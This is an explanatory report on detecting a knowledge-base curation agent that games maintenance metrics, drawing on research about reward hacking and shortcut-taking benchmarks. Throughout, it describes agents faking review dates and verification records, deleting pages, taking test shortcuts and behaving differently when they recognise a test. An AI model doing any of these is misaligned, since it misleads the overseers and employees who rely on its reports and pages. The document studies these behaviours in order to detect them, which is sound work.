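The company can use the log to catch some gaming before any expert opens a page. If a fifth of overdue pages are out of date, an agent that checks them properly should find about 75 bad pages for every 300 it passes, and the company should be able to find corrections or flags for the bad ones. A night with 300 passes and no failures is hard to believe unless the pages were in unusually good condition. However, an agent could hide skipped checks by making a plausible number of easy corrections.

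The company could also start with facts it knows have changed. If the help desk got a new phone number in February, a search will find every page with a March review date that still has the old number. This takes very little work and needs no sampling, but it covers only the changes someone listed. An agent that can see the list could update those facts and ignore the rest.

### Invented dates and language models

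A false date can do harm even when the text is unchanged, because people and programs use dates to decide what to trust. When the NHS tested review dates on a health page in 2018, users at first overlooked them. After the designers moved the dates closer to the text, users read them and said they were helpful.

Language models may respond to dates too. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on a common task in AI search. For each of 129 queries from two standard test collections, an ordinary search program found 100 passages and the model ranked them by relevance. The researchers then put an invented publication date in front of each passage and had the model rank the list again. The passage in 100th place got 1 January 2025, the one above it 1 January 2024, and so on back to 1926 for the passage at the top.

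In a separate test, four of the models chose between two passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. The researchers then dated the chosen passage 1980 and the other 2025, and asked again. The table gives results for six of the models, with a range where the two collections differ.

| Model | How much newer the top ten became, on average | Average places a passage moved | Choices reversed |
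|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3.9 to 4.8 years | 5.0 to 5.3 | 25% |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.2 to 2.8 years | 2.4 to 2.6 | 21% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.0 to 2.8 years | 3.5 to 3.7 | 12% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.8 to 1.5 years | 1.9 to 2.3 | 9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.0 to 3.2 years | 3.6 to 3.8 | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1.3 to 1.4 years | 1.8 to 2.0 | Not tested |

The largest single move was 95 places. Larger models mostly responded less than smaller ones from the same company, but none was immune.

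These figures probably overstate the influence of the dates. The top ten started with the ten oldest dates, so any reshuffling would make it newer on average. A model might reorder the list slightly just because it was ranking for a second time, or because every passage had extra words in front. The paired test has the same weakness, since the only possible change was toward the passage with the newer date. A run with the same date on every passage would have shown how much of the change happens regardless of the dates, but Fang and colleagues don't report one.

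The dates were also extreme, with gaps of up to 99 years, while a curation agent typically replaces a date from last summer with today's. The researchers leave the effect of smaller gaps to future work. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may respond differently. The experiment still gives reason to expect that re-dating a page can change which page an assistant uses, even when nobody has checked the content.

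On-Page.ai studied the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. The summaries cited 24 of the 41 pages on which only the date had changed (59%) and 18 of the 35 with substantial changes (51%), a difference that could easily be chance. They tended to cite pages with more recent dates, but none of the study's tests of this was statistically significant. The vendor's advice that moving the date "appears to work" therefore goes further than its data.

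At the fictional company, the danger is greatest where two pages disagree. Suppose an old VPN guide gives the address of a server that no longer exists, and a newer guide gives the right one. If the agent puts today's date on the old guide without reading it, an assistant that favours recent pages may start giving employees the outdated address.

### What a review record would contain

A date alone gives the next reviewer nothing to check, so the company would also need a record of what the agent did. Existing records tend to cover edits better than reviews. For example, *Document control*, from NHSBSA, which runs business services for the NHS, has fields for the author, approver and details of a change, while its review settings are the date and the interval until the next review.

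A useful record would identify the page version and list each claim the agent tested, the source it consulted, and the result. For a page about refunds, the record might look like this.

| Claim on the page | Source consulted | What the source gave | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds arrive within 14 days | Billing settings, 6 March, 01:12 | 14 days | Holds |
| The refunds desk is on extension 4410 | Staff directory, 6 March, 01:13 | Extension 4417 | Wrong, sent to the page's owner |
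| Customers can't return gift cards | None found | Nothing | Not tested |

Given this record, the page shouldn't get a new review date yet. The untested claim in the last row matters as much as the wrong extension, because a new date would imply that someone had checked it. A program can compare a deadline or a phone number with a database every night, but much prose can't be tested this way. The Government Digital Service argues more broadly that developers can't write tests for documentation as they do for code.

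An agent that fakes a date can also fake a record by filling in the table without opening a source, copying the "14 days" from the page into the third column. The company can prevent this by having separate software fetch the value from the source and write it into the record. The agent could also test only easy claims, such as the product's name, so a different program should choose the claims and always include addresses, limits, deadlines and exceptions. Or the agent could cite another page in the knowledge base, perhaps one it wrote itself, so the company should decide in advance which source counts for each kind of fact, as the company in the exchange-rate case did when it named the treasury's feed.

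An expert can repeat a random sample of the tests. If 1 row in 20 is wrong, a sample of 60 rows will include at least one wrong row about 95% of the time. But most claims on most pages are true, so an agent that writes "holds" in every row without checking will usually be right, and repeating the tests won't expose the rows it guessed correctly.

Planted errors can show whether an agent actually checks pages against their sources. The company copies 20 pages, changes one number in each copy, and puts the copies in the agent's review queue while keeping them hidden from readers. An agent that compares the pages with their sources should report nearly all 20 errors, while one that writes "holds" everywhere will report none. The copies have to look like ordinary pages, because an agent that recognised them could review those 20 carefully and skip the rest.

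## What happens when the edited pages are used

Experts can establish that a page is true, but it is useless to anyone who can't find or follow it. A usage outcome is the result of a person or program using the page, such as a correct answer or a solved support case. Usage outcomes are close to what a company wants from its knowledge base, but they are evidence of an edit's effect rather than the editor's motive.

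Page views and ratings are the weakest measures of usage, and solved support cases are somewhat better. Probe questions are better still. These have known answers, and the company puts them to the knowledge base before and after an edit. Randomised comparisons are the strongest measure. In the gaming version of the VPN merge, where contractors lost their server's address, the fictional company might see these figures.

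| Measure | Month before | Month after |
|---|---|---|
| Views of the VPN pages | 240, on two pages | 290, on one page |
| Support cases about the VPN | 30 | 24 |
| Probe questions answered correctly, one per current claim | 15 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Contractors who connected within an hour of opening the page | 36 of 40 | 6 of 40 |

The higher views and lower case count in the first two rows don't show that the merge succeeded. Views rose because contractors kept reopening the page to look for the missing address, and cases fell because many of them gave up and asked a colleague. The six who still connected had saved the address earlier.

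### Views and ratings

A view count is the number of times people opened a page in a given period. After a merge, the company has to compare the new page's views with the combined views of both old pages, or the surviving page will seem to have gained readers. It also has to decide whether to count an assistant's use of a page, since a page that nobody opens could still be supplying hundreds of answers. The agent's comment on the 120 deleted pages, "No views in 12 months", doesn't rule out that an assistant was using them.

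A new date can raise traffic by itself, since readers and language models may both be more likely to pick pages that look recent. A rise in views after the agent re-dates a page is therefore weak evidence that the page improved.

A page's rating is usually the percentage of votes that are positive. If 200 people read a page and 10 vote, 9 of them positively, the page scores 90%, but the company doesn't know whether it helped the other 190. People also tend to vote before they have tried the instructions. A reader may copy down a phone number, click "helpful", and then call and find that the number is wrong.

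### Solved cases and missing tickets

Support staff can link each case to the page they used to solve it. The company can then calculate the share of linked cases that stay closed for, say, 14 days. This measure is better than a vote because somebody has tried the instructions. The share still depends on which problems came in that month, and a skilled employee can solve a case despite a bad page.

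Companies often measure self-service by counting the searches that aren't followed by a support ticket. Suppose 200 people look up how refunds work and 50 of them open a ticket within a day. The company counts the other 150, or 75%, as having solved their own problem. If an edit then makes the page so confusing that 20 of the 50 give up instead of opening a ticket, the figure rises to 85%.

The company can avoid this mistake by looking for a positive sign of success, such as a VPN connection or a correctly completed refund form. For pages without such a sign, it could phone a random sample of the people who searched and never opened a ticket. Both checks take more work than counting tickets, and neither shows what would have happened without the edit.

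### Probe questions before and after an edit

With probe questions, the company doesn't have to wait for somebody to need a page.

1. Write the questions, and take the answers from the company's records instead of from the page. Otherwise a wrong deadline on the page becomes the "correct" answer.
2. Drop any question that the assistant can answer without the knowledge base.
3. Put the remaining questions to the old and new versions on the same day, using the same assistant. Ask each one several times, because a language model's answers vary.
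4. Count the questions that went from wrong to right, and separately those that went from right to wrong.

The second step matters because a model can answer many questions without the wiki. In *Retrieval as Reasoning*, Ming, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a wiki that a language model had written from source documents. On one public set of 500 questions, the model's F1 score was 0.911 with the wiki and 0.638 with no documents. (F1 measures word overlap between an answer and the correct one, with a maximum of 1.) An agent could have deleted the entire wiki and still kept more than two-thirds of the score. Questions about a company's private facts are less exposed to this problem than questions about well-known software.

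The last step is needed because the total can be misleading. If 80 of 100 answers are correct before an edit and 82 after it, the agent may have fixed two answers and broken none, or fixed twelve and broken ten. Some answers will change by chance, so the company should also test the old version twice to see how many change without an edit.

Probe questions can show that an assistant finds and uses a fact, but not that a hurried employee would. They also cover only what somebody thought to ask. In the VPN example, questions written by office staff might not have mentioned contractors, and the merge would then have scored 14 out of 14.

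### A rewrite that cut 18,282 tokens to 122

Performance on later tasks can expose damage that a maintenance metric would reward. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent working on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated applications such as email. The agent kept notes on what it had learned, and after each task a language model rewrote the notes in full. At step 60 the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent reached with no accumulated notes.

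Zhang and colleagues call this "context collapse". A 99% reduction would have scored very well on the fictional company's metric for mean page length. No such metric was in use, so the collapse is at most gaming by effect. This single episode, chosen as an illustration, shows that one rewrite can do this much harm, but not how often that happens or why a few notes did worse than none.

Zhang and colleagues propose keeping the notes as a list of short items and changing only a few at a time. Each item has an identifier and counts of how often it helped and how often it did harm. The model that carries out a task marks which items were useful or misleading. In a second role, the same model draws lessons from the result, and a third role turns them into small additions or corrections. An ordinary program, not a language model, merges these into the list, and a separate step removes near-duplicates.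 No step rewrites the whole list, so one bad step can't erase it.

The researchers ran their system with and without itemised updates. The agent completed 76.2% of the tasks in one AppWorld test set with the updates and 67.3% without them, while an agent with no notes completed 63.7%. Most of the benefit of keeping notes therefore depended on updating them item by item instead of rewriting them wholesale.

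A company could attach similar counters to the claims on its pages, and a claim like the contractors' server address would soon collect a long record of successful use. But the model that used an item also judges whether it helped, so the counts partly reflect that model's opinion. Both counters also stay at zero for any item that hasn't been used, so they can't be used to tell whether it will be needed later or never.

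### Rewriting a wiki from the questions it fails

Probe questions can guide edits as well as judge them. *WiCER* (Huerta, 2026) first measured results without such guidance. The study used 17 topics, each with 80 invented documents and 400 questions, so no model could know the answers in advance. Claude Sonnet condensed each set of documents into a wiki without seeing the questions. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, then answered the questions from the wiki, and Claude Sonnet scored the answers from 1 to 5.

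When told to cut the text to half its length, Claude Sonnet cut it to 12%, although here too nobody was rewarding short pages. The small model's answers averaged 2.25 with the shortened text, compared with 3.46 with the original documents, and 57% got the lowest mark, compared with 17%.

WiCER stands for "compile, evaluate, refine", and it works as a loop.

1. Compile the documents into a wiki.
2. Ask one probe question about each source document.
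3. For every answer with the lowest mark, go back to the source and extract the facts that the wiki dropped.
4. Compile the wiki again, with an instruction to keep those facts. Huerta calls this "pinning".
5. Repeat until no answer gets the lowest mark or the improvement falls below 10%.

After one or two rounds, the average mark on the probe questions rose from 2.17 to 3.18, and the share of lowest marks fell from 55% to 25%. In a control experiment, pinning random passages instead of the missing facts raised the average by only 0.16, compared with 0.95 for WiCER, so the benefit did not come just from pinning more text.

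This evidence has a serious gap because the reported marks appear to come from the same 80 questions per subject that determined which facts to pin. Pinning the answers to a test will beat pinning random text on that test, so the control doesn't show whether the wiki got better in general. Huerta notes that pinned facts push others out of the wiki, and the facts most at risk are those the probe questions don't cover. Each subject had another 320 questions that could have been used to check this.

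Even the improved wikis gave worse results than the original documents. The small model averaged 3.64 when an ordinary search program gave it five relevant passages from the originals. Larger models may lose less, but a company should check whether people get better answers from shorter pages before it rewards its agent for shortening them.

### Repairing links and recording errors

Ming and colleagues' system, LLM-Wiki, provides more direct evidence that housekeeping helps. Its "Error Book" file lists faults in the wiki, their causes and their current status. After each batch of new pages, a program checks for structural faults such as links to pages that don't exist, and a language model checks for unsupported facts and contradictions. The system turns each cause into a rule, such as never linking to a page that isn't in the index, and adds the rule to the instructions for later batches.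 It fixes simple faults automatically after every batch, while a language model periodically handles those that require judgement. An entry closes when a later check no longer finds the fault.

Broken links made up between 29% and 64% of the faults, depending on the documents, so an agent scored on closed entries could raise its score substantially by fixing links alone. Ming and colleagues also measured the effect on answers by switching the Error Book off. On three question sets, F1 fell by 3.4 to 4.0 points out of 100. With 500 questions in each set, 4 points is equivalent to about 20 fully correct answers. The benefit was modest but consistent across the three sets, and a count of closed entries could not have shown it.

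The same system did slightly worse than the best competitor on questions that a single document could answer (76.0% against 78.3%), which the researchers attribute to its pages sometimes omitting fine local detail. Its advantage was on questions that required several documents, so a company whose readers mostly ask for one phone number or one deadline might see only the drop in accuracy.

### Rewarding an edit by the answer that follows

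If usage outcomes are the better measure, a company could train its agent on them directly. *Memory-R1* (2025) does this for an agent's memory of past conversations. A manager model chooses whether to add, update, or delete an entry, or make no change. According to *MMLA* (2026), which compares several such designs, the manager's reward depends on whether a second model then answers a question correctly. The second model stays frozen during this training, so any improvement in its answers has to come from the memory.

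Under this kind of reward, an agent gains nothing from an edit that leaves the answers unchanged. It also loses no points for leaving a good entry alone, whereas a count of edits would discourage that. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) put an untrained model, GPT-4.1-mini, in the manager's role. The model chose "no change" in 89.3% of 65,411 operations and deleted an entry in only 1.2%. Some of those 58,398 "no change" decisions were surely wrong, but a company that counts edits would treat them all as idleness.

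It is hard to tell which edit led to a correct answer, because the answer may depend on an entry that the agent saved hundreds of operations earlier. *Fine-Mem* (2026) addresses this by generating questions from each new piece of text and rewarding the operation that stored it. It also assigns part of the final reward to particular steps. *DeltaMem* (2026) mainly rewards the change in the memory, by comparing the result with a generated target. This gives the agent quicker feedback, but it is closer to comparing contents than to testing what happens when they are used.

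A manager model learns from the questions it is given in training. If none of them concern payroll backups, the model isn't penalized for losing information about those backups.

### When fewer notes or pages give better answers

This doesn't mean an agent should keep everything. An agent can do worse with notes than without them, as one of the models that freely maintained its own memory did in *Useful Memories Become Faulty*. Zhang and colleagues found something similar on two financial tests when the agent had no correct answers to learn from. With the method that rewrites its notes in full, accuracy fell from 70.7% without notes to 68.3% on one test, and from 67.5% to 62.5% on the other. Their own itemised method also did worse than no notes on the first test, at 67.3%, but did much better on the second.

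They also deliberately gave the itemised method harmful lessons on the first test, this time with correct answers available. One harmful lesson in every five steps left accuracy at 76.1%, still above the 70.7% without notes. A harmful lesson at every step lowered it to 66.7%. Occasional bad entries may do little damage, but a steady supply can make the collection worse than having no notes.

True but irrelevant pages can do harm too. In Huerta's study, the small model got the lowest mark on 557 questions when given all 80 documents, but a 4 or 5 on the same questions when given only a few retrieved passages. The correct document was among the 80, but the model failed to use it. The search program failed on other questions, so the two methods produced the lowest mark about equally often. Still, the 557 cases show that irrelevant documents can keep a model from answering a question it could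 answer with fewer documents.

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reports that clearing old material from an agent's working text improved performance by 29% on an internal test of agents that search for information. Adding a tool that saves notes outside that text raised the gain to 39%. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the test involved an agent's working text during one job rather than a company's permanent record.

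How much deletion helps seems to depend on whether entries conflict and whether space is short. *AtomMem* (2026) trained an agent to manage its memory, then disabled one operation at a time. Performance fell substantially without updates but hardly changed without deletions. The researchers attribute the small effect of deletions to tasks in which facts accumulate without contradicting each other. Both operations mattered more when the researchers limited the number of entries. At the fictional company, deleting a page about a discontinued product will help most if the assistant could confuse that product with a current one.

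### Randomised comparison

Before-and-after figures can mislead even when the outcome is worth measuring. If support cases fall after a merge, the cause may be the merge, a new version of the VPN program or the summer holidays. A randomised comparison deals with this by choosing at random which pages get the edit, so that other causes affect the edited and unedited pages about equally.

*Wikipedia Matters* (2023) is a good model for this design. Hinnosaar and colleagues added material to randomly chosen Wikipedia pages about Spanish cities and compared tourists' overnight stays in those cities with stays elsewhere. Stays rose where the pages had improved, and most of the increase came from cities whose pages had been short and incomplete. They measured the outcome with travel records, which no editor could influence by adjusting a page's date or wording. Page views would have been easier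 to collect, but they wouldn't have shown that anybody acted on the new material.

### Hiding 60 of the 120 deleted pages

The Wikipedia experiment added text, but the fictional company needs to know what happens when text is removed. If the agent had submitted its list of 120 pages for approval instead of deleting them, the company could have tested the list.

1. Fix the list, so that the agent can't change it once the test begins.
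2. Choose 60 pages at random and hide them from readers and from the assistant for four weeks. Pages on the same subject should be hidden or left visible together, or a visible page will stand in for its hidden twin.
3. Leave the other 60 in place, and keep copies of everything.
4. Record each search for which one of the 120 pages is the best match, whether or not it is hidden, and find out whether the person got what they needed.

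The searches in the last step allow a fair comparison of the two groups. Suppose 11 searches best match a visible page and 9 of them succeed, while 9 best match a hidden page and 6 of them succeed. The success rate is 15 percentage points lower for the hidden pages, but with so few searches, the 95% interval runs from about 49 points lower to 21 points higher. The company can't conclude that deletion is harmful or that it is safe.

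Rarely used pages will nearly always cause this problem. If people need a page once a year on average, at random times, the chance that anyone needs it during a four-week test is

1 − e^(−28/365) ≈ 7%.

The payroll page also has only an even chance of being among the 60 hidden pages, so the test has less than a 4% chance of exposing its loss. The page would have to stay hidden for about three years before there was a 95% chance that somebody had needed it. The agent's own rule is not much safer, because even if its view count included every use, about 37% of pages that people need once a year would go 12 months without a view.

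The test is better at judging the whole list than any single page on it. If people needed each of the 60 hidden pages once a year, the company should expect someone to need one four or five times in the four weeks, and it would almost certainly see at least one such case. But the test will usually miss one essential page among 59 dead ones. An agent could hide a harmful deletion among harmless ones, which would keep the average loss small.

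The timing of a test can also mislead. A page about annual tax forms may be of no use until January, when it becomes essential, so a test in June would wrongly clear it for deletion.

A probe question is generally weaker evidence than the randomised test, but it is more useful for needs that are rare and have serious consequences if unmet. The company can ask "How do we restore the payroll system from a backup?" on any day and see whether the assistant still has an answer. It could also ask each page's owner what would happen if somebody needed the page after it was gone. Moving pages to a separately searchable archive would remove most of the clutter and make a mistake easy to reverse.

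### CNET's removal of old articles

In 2023, the technology news site CNET removed thousands of old articles in the hope of ranking higher in Google's search results. It chose which articles to remove partly by how many views they got. Google replied publicly that deleting pages merely because they are old does not improve a site's ranking.

This resembles the fictional company's problem, except that CNET was open about its motive. It removed the articles to improve its search ranking, so the removals count as gaming by motive if ranking is treated as the maintenance metric. But the motive doesn't determine their effect. Some of the articles were probably useless, while others may have been the only surviving review of an old device that somebody still owned.

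Google's reply is about how its search engine treats a site, not whether readers are better off. Even if CNET's traffic had risen afterwards, nobody could have said how much the removals had contributed, because CNET did not leave a random half of the articles in place for comparison.

### How an agent can game a usage score

Usage scores are harder to game than counts of edits, but an agent can still game them. It can raise views by putting popular search words in a title, or by splitting one set of instructions across four pages so that readers have to open them all. It can reduce support tickets by deleting the help desk's phone number. If the company counts only cases that staff solved using a linked page, the agent can write pages for the easiest problems and neglect the rest.

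An agent that knows the probe questions can game them in a simpler way, by writing a page that answers exactly those questions in the same words. The score rises to nearly 100% even though the other 2,000 pages haven't changed.

A system can also produce this result without bad intent. *Streaming Knowledge Compilation* (Huerta, 2026) extends WiCER to a wiki that takes in news every day. The system pins the facts it predicts will matter, then generates one question from each newly pinned fact, with that fact as the correct answer. These questions can test whether the wiki kept what it had just pinned, but not whether it pinned the right facts. Huerta therefore adds standing questions that don't depend on which facts were pinned that day.

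In the same paper, the wiki scored higher on financial news under automatic marking than an ideal version given perfect foresight, which should be impossible if the marks are sound. Huerta reports that a language model is an unreliable judge of facts newer than its training. Most of a company's internal facts are unknown to any model, so the marking should compare answers with the company's records where possible.

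The usual defence is to hold some questions back. Suppose the company writes 200 probe questions, divides them at random into two halves and shows the agent one half. The assistant starts with 70 correct answers in each half. After the agent has edited the pages for a month, the assistant gets 95 of the shown questions right and 72 of the held-out ones. The rise of 25 on the shown questions is real, but the rise of 2 on the held-out questions is the better estimate of how much the knowledge base improved, and it could easily be chance.

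A gap like this is gaming by effect, but it is weak evidence of motive. An honest agent that repairs every failure it is shown will also improve most on the questions it has seen, and WiCER is meant to work this way.

Held-out questions lose their value if the company keeps using them to choose between versions. Suppose 20 versions of a page are equally good and each would score 70% on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points from chance alone. The best score will be about 76%, and a manager who picks that version will believe the page has improved. *WikiSkill* (Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides its tasks into three sets. Agents learn from the first set, and the system keeps a change to an agent's instructions only if the agent then beats the best score so far on the second set. The third set is only for reporting the final result.

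One of their results shows how much the score on a single set can overstate a system's ability. On a test of household tasks in a simulated home, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 100% on the second set before it had learned anything, so no change could improve the score and be accepted. On the third set it scored 85.9%. The second set didn't contain the tasks that the model would fail, though nobody had fitted anything to it.

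Training data can also leak into a test. *DeltaMem* points out that the models in Memory-R1 were trained directly on LoCoMo, the collection of long conversations that *DeltaMem* uses to compare the two systems. A high LoCoMo score is weaker evidence that a manager trained this way would handle a different company's records.

A company can test the edited pages with held-out questions that readers ask after the agent has finished editing, since the agent can't have written pages to fit them. It should submit them through ordinary user accounts so that the agent can't recognise a test in the search log. But readers mostly ask about common problems, so the held-out questions will cover the payroll backup only if somebody adds a question about it.

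## Evidence about why the agent made the edit

Held-out questions can't show whether the agent made the edit to raise the score. With a person, one would ask what they wanted, but Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) note in *The Reasons that Agents Act* that intention has no universally accepted definition and that ascribing it to AI systems is contentious.

"It re-dated the pages for the score" might mean that the agent's training or instructions rewarded the score, that the agent gave the score as its reason, or that it would have re-dated fewer pages under a different metric. A company can still check each of these.

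### Rewards and stated reasons

Rewards are the easiest of the three to check, because the company wrote the instructions. But the fictional company's agent worked under the same metric in both histories of the 300 re-dated pages. If a reward were enough to show that an edit was made for the score, a night of careful reviews would also count as gaming by motive.

An agent may also pursue something other than what its training rewarded. Ward and colleagues discuss experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers later put the coin in front of the trained agent, it ignored the coin and went on to the end. Another agent, trained with coins in various places, did collect them. Similarly, a curation agent rewarded for adding dates to pages it had checked could have learned to add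 dates without checking the pages.

Training affects how often agents take shortcuts. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) compared DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share a design and initial training but differ in their later training. R1-Zero, whose later training was reinforcement learning, took shortcuts in 13.9% of runs, compared with 0.6% for V3. The comparison can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of other differences in the later training. A company that knows how a model was trained can adjust its estimate of how likely gaming is before it looks at any edit, but it can't tell from the training which edits are gaming.

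Stated reasons are weak evidence because a model can leave out what influenced it, but they are still worth checking for admissions. In Thaman's tests, 72% of the shortcut runs from models that displayed their reasoning included an explicit justification for the shortcut, often that it was more efficient. Monitoring only the reasoning would have missed the other 28%.

### Testing whether an outcome was intended

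Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to define intention by what an agent would have done in other circumstances. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from the idea that an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently if the action had not affected that outcome.

Ward and colleagues build on this definition. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If Bob were certain to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

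For re-dating, their condition is roughly this:

value of re-dating ≤ value of leaving the pages alone, with the outcome guaranteed

Suppose a higher score is worth 10 units to the agent, correct pages are worth nothing to it, and the effort of re-dating them subtracts 1 unit. Re-dating is then worth 9, and leaving the pages alone is worth 0. If the company guaranteed the higher score, leaving the pages alone would be worth 10 and the agent would stop re-dating them, so it intends to raise the score. If the company guaranteed correct pages instead, leaving them alone would still be worth 0 and the agent would keep re-dating them, so it doesn't intend to make the pages correct.

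An agent with two sufficient reasons is harder to classify. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the case of a man who plants a bomb to kill two people, when either death would be reason enough. He would plant it even if it could affect only one of them, whichever one that was, so the simple test implies that he intends neither death. Both papers solve this by looking for the smallest set of outcomes that together account for the action. Similarly, if an agent reviews pages for both the score and accuracy, and either would be enough, it will keep reviewing after the company removes the metric, even though the score was one of its reasons.

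The answer also depends on which alternative the action is compared with. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative was not working, but only to impress his girlfriend if the alternative was a job at the same pay that would have pleased his parents. By the same reasoning, an agent that puts dates on pages it hasn't read, instead of doing nothing, intends to raise the score. But reading the pages first would have raised the score just as much, so the agent must have skipped the reading for some other reason, such as saving effort.

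A company doesn't know what its agent values, so Ward and colleagues propose a version of their definition that relies only on behaviour. It tests whether the agent acts differently when the outcome is guaranteed. They prove that this version gives the same answer as the original if the agent always does what is best for its goals, however circumstances change, and switches from its default only to do better. Language models meet these conditions approximately at best.

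They tried the test on GPT-4. When the user asked whether someone having a heart attack should chew aspirin, the model said to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin, which suggests that it had intended to get the user medical help.

The same test failed on a translation. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that the model had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have alerted the model to what the text was, or changed how it weighed helpfulness against harm. A company could misread its agent in the same way if it said, "Your review score doesn't count this week," and the agent re-dated fewer pages because it now thought nobody needed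 the dates.

### Running the same agent with and without the metric

Researchers who studied rewarded human editors had to estimate what those editors would have done without the reward, but a company can run an AI agent with and without the reward and compare its edits.

1. Make identical copies of the knowledge base, the agent and its instructions, so that every run begins with the same pages and the same overdue reviews.
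2. In the first condition, keep the sentence in the instructions that tells the agent it is scored on the share of pages reviewed within 180 days.
3. In the second, remove that sentence and the score, but keep the instruction to maintain accurate pages.
4. In the third, replace the metric with another, such as the number of duplicates. This shows whether the agent responds to this particular metric or just does more of everything when it has a score.
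5. Repeat each condition several times.
6. Compare the number of re-datings, then check what the agent did before entering each date.

The fictional company might get these averages.

| Condition | Pages re-dated in a week | Pairs of pages merged in a week |
|---|---|---|
| Scored on the share of pages reviewed | 400 | 15 |
| No score | 90 | 15 |
| Scored on the number of duplicates | 95 | 60 |

The metric accounts for about 310 of the 400 weekly re-datings (400 − 90), or 78%. If repeated runs gave 380 to 420 re-datings with the metric and 75 to 105 without it, chance would be unlikely to explain the difference. The third row shows that the agent does more of whatever the company counts.

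The 310 re-datings may still have been useful. The company introduced the metric to get more pages reviewed, and it may have worked. As with the burst of re-datings before a deadline, the extra edits could be careful reviews, false dates or a mixture. Judged by motive, all 310 are gaming, because the agent would not have made them without the metric, but judged by effect, only the re-datings of unread pages are. An expert check like the one on the 300 pages would show whether the extra dates can be trusted.

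The test can also miss gaming. If training has given the agent a habit of re-dating pages, removing a sentence from its instructions may change nothing, just as the CoinRun agent kept running to the end of the level when the coin was elsewhere. The company would then have to compare versions of the agent with different training, which few customers can do. An agent that recognises the copied knowledge base as a test could also re-date only 90 pages in every condition, then go back to re-dating 400 in the real knowledge base.

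### BaitBench: adding a rule against shortcuts

In a related experiment, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (*BAITBENCH*, 2026) kept the score the same and changed the rules. They had seven AI agents write programs to predict values in tables of invented data. Every task contained a shortcut that raised the score on visible test data but did not work on a hidden set, and the agents could ignore it. Two of the three kinds of task had a real pattern to find. The third had none, so the honest result was a score no better than guessing.

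In half the runs, the agents also received a validity rule, under which gains from quirks of the test data did not count and the agents were to report any they suspected. Two language models judged whether each submitted solution was reward hacking. The table gives their average verdict for four of the agents and for all seven.

| Agent | Shortcut rate without the rule | Shortcut rate with the rule |
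|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All seven | 60.2% | 54.0% |

GPT-5.4 accounts for most of the overall drop, and the rise for DeepSeek could be due to chance. Kimi's rates are low partly because it recorded no experiments in many runs.

One innocent explanation is that the agents didn't know the shortcut was unwelcome. To test this, the researchers matched 552 pairs of runs with the same agent and data, where only one run in each pair included the rule. In 337 pairs, the agent took the shortcut without the rule, and in 282 of those (84%) it also took it with the rule, so the missing rule can't be the whole explanation for most runs. In another 27 pairs, the agent took the shortcut only when the rule was present, so some of the switching was probably random.

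The rule had more effect on what the agents wrote. Prasad and colleagues could compare the agents' comments in 238 of the 282 pairs where the agent took a shortcut both times. The share in which the agent questioned its method's validity but still submitted the solution rose from 9.7% to 26.5%. In a smaller test, they required agents to label each experiment valid, invalid or unsure. Among runs with at least one recorded experiment, the shortcut rate was 56.3% with the labels and 55.6% without. A company that makes its agent certify every review may therefore add paperwork without getting the agent to read more.

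These rates measure effect more than motive. The judges had instructions to count a solution as reward hacking if it did well on the visible data but failed the real task, even if the agent reached it through ordinary attempts to improve the score. The judges agreed with each other on 93.6% of runs, but each matched human reviewers on only 19 of the 25 cases that the researchers had chosen largely for their difficulty. Every run included a score, so the experiment can't show what the agents would have done without one.

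### Shortcuts that software can recognise

Thaman and another group tried to avoid relying on a judge's opinion. In Thaman's benchmark, agents carry out multi-step jobs such as cleaning data and searching records. Software logs every command and every file the agent opens or changes, and a separate program recalculates the answers. Fixed rules then identify shortcuts from these records. The benchmark scores correctness and shortcuts separately, so an agent that copies the right answer from a file outside the task gets credit for the answer but is also flagged for taking a shortcut.

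Thaman tested 13 models, all from 2025 or earlier. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 took no shortcuts on the standard tasks, and R1-Zero had the highest rate, at 13.9%. A manual check of 100 runs found three false alarms among 50 flagged runs and no missed shortcuts among the other 50.

Thaman also made the honest work harder while leaving the shortcuts unchanged. The median honest solution went from 12 tool uses to 23, and the shortcut rate rose for all 13 models. Sonnet's rate rose from 0% to 1.8%, and Opus's from 0% to 1.2%. If curation agents behave similarly, false review dates should be most common on the pages that take longest to check, so an audit of short, simple pages would underestimate how common they are.

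In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in 21 text games, including word puzzles and negotiations. The agents could use a simulated file system while they played, and software flagged any use of a planted shortcut. Twelve models played sets of three consecutive games and used a shortcut in 17.2% of the sets on average, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. In a separate test of five models, instructions that forbade hacking reduced shortcut use but didn't eliminate it.

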